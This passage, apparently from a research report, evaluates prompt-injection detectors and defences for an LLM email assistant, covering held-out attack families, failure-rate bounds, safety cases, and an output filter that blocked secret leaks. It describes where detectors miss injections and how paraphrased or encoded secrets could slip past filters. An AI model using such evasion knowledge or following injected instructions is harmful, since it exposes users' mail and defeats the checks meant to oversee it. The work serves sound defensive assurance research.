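| Prompt-Guard-2, small | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 47% | 81% | 8% |

The new kinds of attack were not always harder to detect, and every detector did better on jailbreaks than on direct injections. Developers may have trained these detectors on any of the four kinds, so the experiment shows whether a threshold carries over to other kinds of attack, but not how well the detectors handle kinds of attack absent from their training.

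The 69% for ProtectAI-v2 and the 81% for Qwen have different causes. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on documents with a changed task, which is worse than guessing, so moving the threshold could not help much. Qwen's AUC was 0.91, but its threshold was far too strict for documents and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The email team could correct an error like Qwen's by resetting the threshold on its own harmless mail, without seeing any attacks of the new kind.

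Biswas stresses that the detectors are almost certain when they are wrong, because the attacks missed by the three released detectors received average scores below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores result largely from the thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028, since an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold. It is more concerning that a standard check of the scores can hide the problem. This check, calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted probability of an attack and the actual frequency. For the large Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful content in documents, the error was only 0.06 overall, because 93% of the documents were harmless, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

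### Defences on other tasks

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a platform for running published defences on tasks and benchmarks that their developers had not necessarily used. These are the success rates of injections that simply state the attacker's request, on two of the platform's 13 tasks:

| Defence | Questions about short passages | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
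| None | 86% | 85% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 85% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 80% |
| DataSentinel | 47% | 13% |

PromptGuard stops most attacks on short passages but none on long reports. Length is a likely reason, because a short injection is a tiny part of a long report, and PromptGuard prevented hardly any attacks on five of the six tasks with long texts. DataSentinel seems to do better on long reports, but it also blocked harmless ones, which lowered the quality score of the summaries from 0.24 to 0.06 when there was no attack.

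Testing on established benchmarks can miss such failures. No attacks succeeded against PromptGuard on two general benchmarks, where 44% and 72% succeeded without a defence. PISanitizer cut the success rate from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo but barely changed it on WASP, a benchmark of web pages (37% without it, 38% with it). Geng and colleagues did not use the same language model on every benchmark, so some differences between benchmarks may be due to the model. The comparison of short passages with long reports avoids this problem because the underlying model was the same for both.

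Another of their tests comes close to using a new mutation family. An attacker who wants a wrong answer can plant false information without giving any instruction, so an injection detector has nothing to find. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time both with PIGuard and without a defence, although PIGuard had reduced the success rate of ordinary injections on the same questions from 49% to 21%.

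### Why did one detector catch nearly everything?

Nayan and colleagues had a much better result with AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. They left out each of four attack families in turn:

| Family left out | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | 100% | 0% |
| PLeak | 99.9% | 0% |
| PromptFuzz | 100% | 0% |
| Zhang et al. | 100% | 0% |

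The mean is 99.98%. Each round had about 2,000 test cases, half of them attacks, so the detector missed roughly one attack in 4,000. Chance errors within these families are therefore negligible. The task may still have been easy, or the families may be so similar that leaving one out hardly matters.

A test case here is a group of messages. AdvGuard links each message from a user to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and a classifier then uses only the pattern and strength of the links, not the wording of the messages. The four families are all automated methods that send many related queries, so they probably leave much the same pattern. Removing one from training still leaves three that show it, so the four may amount to a single family for a detector that relies on repetition.

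Other evidence also suggests that the attacks were easy to find. In a separate test on conversations, a simple statistical check for unusually large groups of similar messages caught 100% of the attacks before the trained classifier ran. The classifier then reduced false alarms, for example from 6.7% to 3.2% on real chatbot conversations. The held-out experiment had no false alarms, which suggests that its harmless examples were easier to classify than those conversations.

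In one contrary result, a simpler classifier that ignored the links was right only 40% of the time on average, and Nayan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the links is essential. But always giving the more common of two answers would be right at least half the time, so the 40% probably has more to do with that classifier than with the difficulty of the task.

The generalisation seems real but narrow. AdvGuard depends on something that attackers using these methods find hard to avoid, so it does not need to know how they word their queries. That is a better basis for catching new attacks than a list of familiar phrases. But it should fail against a family that needs only one or two messages. The part of AdvGuard that reads messages individually caught 69% of attacks in the conversation test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions and very varied queries may escape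 detection, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Four families are also too few to say much about a fifth. The email company could use such a detector only against senders who keep trying, since it would probably miss an injection that works the first time.

### From detectors to agents

An injection that a detector misses may still fail against the agent. Biswas tested the document-embedded injections on two small Qwen models, and they worked 41% and 43% of the time. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of these injections, but only 26% of the total both got past it and worked on the larger model. The injections it caught would have worked about as often as those it missed, so it did not selectively stop the effective ones.

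The failure rate of an agent behind a detector is

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \Pr[\text{miss}] \times \Pr[\text{agent obeys} \mid \text{miss}].$$

A new mutation family can change both factors in opposite directions. For example, heavily re-encoded text might pass the detector more often but be harder for the agent to follow. We therefore can't assume that the gaps measured for detectors also apply to the email assistant.

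No published study appears to have repaired an agent using the failures from some mutation families and then measured how often it fails on a family left out of the fuzzing campaign. In related experiments on agents, the US AI Safety Institute held out user tasks, and Meng and colleagues removed mutation operators only to see what each added to the search.

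## What assurance claim can the evidence support?

After 1,000 clean runs, each on a new injection, the email team can claim that version 4.2 sends mail to an outsider in fewer than 0.4% of runs. The claim holds only for injections from the team's fuzzer, and only while nobody changes the assistant. No number of such runs would show that the assistant is secure against prompt injection in general. For attacks that the fuzzer never generates, the company has to rely mainly on rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

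### Böhme and Spring on what fuzzing can show

Böhme argues that a security certificate can give statistical guarantees if it states the conditions under which they hold. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that fuzzing gives "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities that remain.

Spring imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. Spring gives two reasons why testers can't estimate the number of vulnerabilities in a program the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by taking two catches and counting the fish that turn up in both. Testers often can't tell whether two crashes reveal the same vulnerability, and the method needs two independent catches, which a program's outputs don't provide.

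Spring also argues that no general method can identify all vulnerable states. Such a method could decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited and that companies should invest in fast repairs and resilient systems.

Spring and Böhme can both be correct, because Spring asks how many vulnerabilities remain and Böhme asks how likely the next input is to reveal one. There could be an unlimited number of messages that make an assistant leak, even if it leaks on only one in a million messages from a given source. Calculating the zero-failure bound requires a verdict on each run, but it doesn't require listing the vulnerabilities or telling them apart.

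| Premise | What needs it | Does it hold for the email assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can tell failures apart | Estimates of how many remain | Often not, since two injections may or may not work for the same reason |
| Runs are independent | The zero-failure bound | Yes, with random inputs, new random seeds and a restored mailbox, but not if the fuzzer learns |
| The failure rate stays constant | The zero-failure bound | Only while the model, instructions and tools stay the same |
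| The judge recognises failures | The zero-failure bound | Largely for outgoing mail, less so for leaks by other routes |
| Future inputs come from the tested source | Any prediction about use | Plausible for ordinary mail, false for attackers |

A language model can behave randomly and still satisfy the independence premise. Böhme distinguishes between tests whose outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and tests whose outcomes vary because something has changed between runs, such as the contents of a mailbox. To check for such changes, he suggests the turning point test, which counts how often a value is higher than both its neighbours or lower than both. In a random series, this is true of about two thirds of values. The email team would have to apply the test to something like hourly failure counts, because a sequence of passes and failures has too many ties.

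The last premise in the table fails for attackers. Böhme accepts this limit, since his estimate of residual risk covers only attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Spring's practical advice is therefore sound for the email company, but the argument about counting vulnerabilities doesn't undermine a bound on the failure rate.

### A defensible claim and an overstated one

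Suppose the team froze its fuzzer before the test, and the judge, a search of the mail log, flagged none of the 1,000 runs. The team also staged 100 runs in which the assistant did send mail to an outsider, using varied addresses and formats, and the search flagged all of them. The team could then make this claim:

> Version 4.2 runs with the listed model, instructions, tools, filters and sampling settings. The user asks for a summary of new mail, which includes one injection from the fuzzer frozen on 1 October. The injection is equally likely to come from each of the eight families. The probability that the assistant sends mail to an outsider is below 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

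The marketing department might prefer a shorter one:

> Our assistant is 99.6% secure against prompt injection.

To calculate the 0.4%, the team allows a 2.5% chance of error for the runs and 2.5% for the judge. The clean runs bound the rate of flagged failures at 0.37%, and the staged leaks show that the judge catches at least 96.4% of failures like them:

$$\frac{1-0.025^{1/1000}}{0.025^{1/100}} \approx \frac{0.37\%}{0.964} \approx 0.38\%.$$

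The two claims use the same number but need very different evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence for the defensible claim | What the overstated claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| System | A record of every component during the test | Results for all future versions |
| Source of injections | 1,000 random draws from the frozen fuzzer | A random sample of what attackers will send |
| User's request | The same request in every run | A sample of real requests |
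| Failure | 100 staged leaks, all flagged | A judge that detects every kind of harm |
| Attempts | One injection per run | Campaigns by attackers who revise their messages |
| Confidence | 2.5% for the runs, 2.5% for the judge | A stated confidence level |

The biggest gap is in where the injections come from. Even if the assistant had also passed on eight held-out families, up to 31% of all families could still defeat it, and that bound assumes the eight are a random sample. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. At a failure rate of 0.38%, someone who sends a hundred independent injections from the same fuzzer has a 32% chance of at least one success, and someone who revises them may do better. The team should report the results from its adaptive campaigns and held-out families beside the defensible claim, rather than merge everything into one percentage.

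### Changes that make old evidence expire

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

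Most changes to the email assistant have the same effect:

- A model update can change the reply to any input, so the 1,000 runs no longer bound the failure rate. The team can still reuse the fuzzer and the mail-log search.
- A new tool, such as one that sends calendar invitations, creates a route for leaks that no earlier run offered. The mail-log search doesn't cover this route, so the team needs a new judge as well as new runs.
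- A changed prompt can matter as much as a new model, as the removal of a single cue did in the SSCBench experiments.

A filter that can only block outgoing mail may be an exception. If it acts after the assistant has finished, every run that passed without the filter would also pass with it, so the old bound still holds. This reasoning fails if the assistant learns about the block and can try another route.

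The team may be tempted to keep the old bound after a change that looks harmless, such as a new signature under each email. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for the remaining doubt, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the assumption $A$ is false:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \Pr[\text{failure} \mid A] + \Pr[\text{not } A].$$

If the team is 99% sure that the signature makes no difference, the limit rises from 0.4% to 1.4% (leaving aside the chance that the 0.4% was wrong). Another 1,000 clean runs on the new version would bring it back to 0.4%. A claim about a hosted model also needs an expiry date, because the provider may change the model without notice.

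### One in a million takes three million clean runs

Some industries need failure rates far below 0.4%. Critical systems in airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing for such a requirement would take. If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights, it runs for $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

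The zero-failure bound has the same problem, because lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the email team would need 2,995,731 clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them failed. At 30 seconds each, three million runs would take nearly three years on one copy of the assistant, or about ten days on a hundred copies. They could cost from $90,000, at the three cents per run of Bhardwaj's simple experiments, to $45 million, at the top of his estimate for complex agents.

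This is expensive but possible, and Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. A flight-control computer processes about ten inputs a second, so testers can hardly run it faster than in flight. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, testing cuts the expected wait for a failure from over a million years to 16 days. The email assistant is more like the second system. If it receives one injection a day, three million runs cover over 8,000 years of use.

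In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has eased the statistical problem, but add that doubts about the test set-up and the judge then become more important. If the simulated mailbox differs from the real one in some way that matters, three million clean runs may be weak evidence about the real failure rate. They deny having proposed a universal limit, such as the one in 10,000 that others often attribute to them. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

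The team also cannot establish a very low failure rate by extrapolating from its repairs. The 1993 paper gives test data for a command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them prevents fewer failures.

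### How much can prior evidence add?

A Bayesian can combine the test with earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. In terms of runs instead of hours, the probability that the next $m$ runs are clean after $n$ clean runs is then about

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, this observer expects another 1,000 with a probability of 50%, and a million with a probability of only 0.1%.

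In the simplest version of their model, prior evidence counts as $b$ additional clean runs, so the probability becomes $(b+n)/(b+n+m)$. For an observer to give an even chance to a million more clean runs after testing only 1,000, $b$ has to be 999,000, which means the observer thought the chance was nearly even before the test.

A good record with earlier versions cannot justify such a strong prior. If 20 earlier releases had all met the target, the usual formula for an observer who knows nothing else, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, would give the next release a 95% chance of meeting it. But the team couldn't know that the earlier releases had met a target of one in a million unless it had tested each one millions of times. The formula also assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, which is doubtful after a change of model. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record and a long test together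 support only a somewhat stronger claim than either alone.

In 2011, they proposed a different use for evidence of good design practice. It can support a "probability of perfection", the probability that the system has no faults, even though it does not show that the failure rate is below any particular number. This probability would be hard to defend for a language model, which has some chance of producing almost any text, but it makes sense for a few lines of ordinary code.

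### An output filter with no leaks in 15,000 attacks

The April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compared the two kinds of protection. The target was a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets, such as an access token. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the built-in safety filters off. The same model powered the attacker, which wrote ten prompts per round and revised them according to how much the chatbot revealed. The study made over 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. Each secret was worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a leak counted as critical at 0.9.

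| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences combined | None in 500 |

Short tests gave little warning that a defence would later fail. The defence that did not fail until round 277 leaked in only 0.4% of attacks during its first 25 rounds, with a worst score of 0.05.

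The output filter is a piece of code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with this filter. (It describes six campaigns of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to one configuration.)

If the attacks had been independent, 15,000 without a leak would bound the leak rate for that attacker at about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. But the attacker based each round on earlier ones, so the attacks were not independent. Counting campaigns instead gives three without a leak against the filter alone, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 63% for such campaigns.

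The scoring program looks for the secrets and for phrases from the hidden instructions, much as the filter does, so the filter would already have blocked most replies that the program could count as leaks. A paraphrased or encoded secret could get past both, as the paper acknowledges. The count of zero leaks therefore mainly confirms that the filter worked as written. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells such testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

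The ninth configuration had every defence except the output filter, and 23 of 5,000 attacks on it produced a leak. The worst score was 0.10, less than a single secret would add, so no attack revealed a complete secret. Together, the defences in this configuration were therefore more effective than the paper's summary might suggest, which is that every defence that relied on the model broke.

The design of the filter provides better evidence than the attack count. The filter compares the model's finished reply with a fixed text, and the wording of an attack cannot change how it does this. Somebody who checks the code can conclude that no reply containing an exact copy of a secret will get through, even if the attack belongs to a family nobody has invented yet. The 15,000 attacks could not support this conclusion, because they all came from one attacker.

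However, the conclusion covers only exact copies, and the check of the code may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. For example, the filter's code could be correct while the server sends some replies without filtering them.

For the email company, checking recipients is easier than filtering text, because it can list all its own addresses but not every way of expressing a confidential message.

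### Combining tests and design in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues for direct evidence of dependability, because the claim then doesn't depend on whether the developers' working practices are effective. Numbers are useful in such an argument but not always available. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that statistical methods don't suit every piece of software, but that where they do, they help to manage the risks of the whole system.

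The email company could make its safety case easier by changing the design. While the assistant summarises the inbox, it can read all the mail but send messages only to company addresses. While it answers a customer, it can write only to that customer and read only their correspondence with the company. The safety case would then have four parts:

- The mail tool rejects outside addresses during summaries. The evidence is a check of its code, tests of the installed version, and a check that no other tool can send anything out. This covers all injections.
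- The assistant cannot show a customer other people's mail, because it has no access to it. It might still reveal an internal note about the customer, and here the company needs repeated runs and a judge that reads the replies.
- Attackers may use injections unlike those in the test. Held-out families and adaptive campaigns show how well the protection carries over to some of them, but give no general bound. The company therefore limits the damage by logging all replies and keeping a way to switch the assistant off.
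- The evidence applies to the tested versions. The company records them and tests again after every change.

The design reduces how much depends on the model's failure rate. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini apply the same idea. They never allow a safety case to assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that need a lower risk must have separate safety mechanisms.

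The team needs to test its defences together rather than multiply their separate failure rates. If a detector misses 1% of injections and the model obeys 1% of them, the combination fails once in 10,000 cases only if the two fail independently, and once in 100 if they fail on the same injections. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others for programmers, and presumably for models too.

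Tests and design arguments do reinforce each other when both concern the same part. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, discuss a theory that starts from confidence that software has no faults and arrives at a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failure. Suppose that, after checking the code, the team is 90% sure that the address check has no faults. If it does have one, the failure rate is some unknown $q$. After $n$ clean independent runs, the probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ is

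$$\frac{0.1\,y\,(1-y)}{0.9+0.1\,y}, \qquad y=(1-q)^n.$$

This is at most 2.6% for any value of $q$. Without the runs it could be as high as 10%, and the observer who had only the runs and knew nothing about the design would put it at 50%. For attacks from a different source, the runs may not help, so the figure could return to 10%. It would not go higher, because the 90% refers to faults of any kind.

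The 90% is still a judgement. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) adds that only testing can validate our understanding of the real world, including the people who operate a system. The address check might work perfectly and still let mail out if one of the company's own addresses is a mailing list with an outside member. Checking the code would not reveal this, but sending a test message to each of the company's addresses could.
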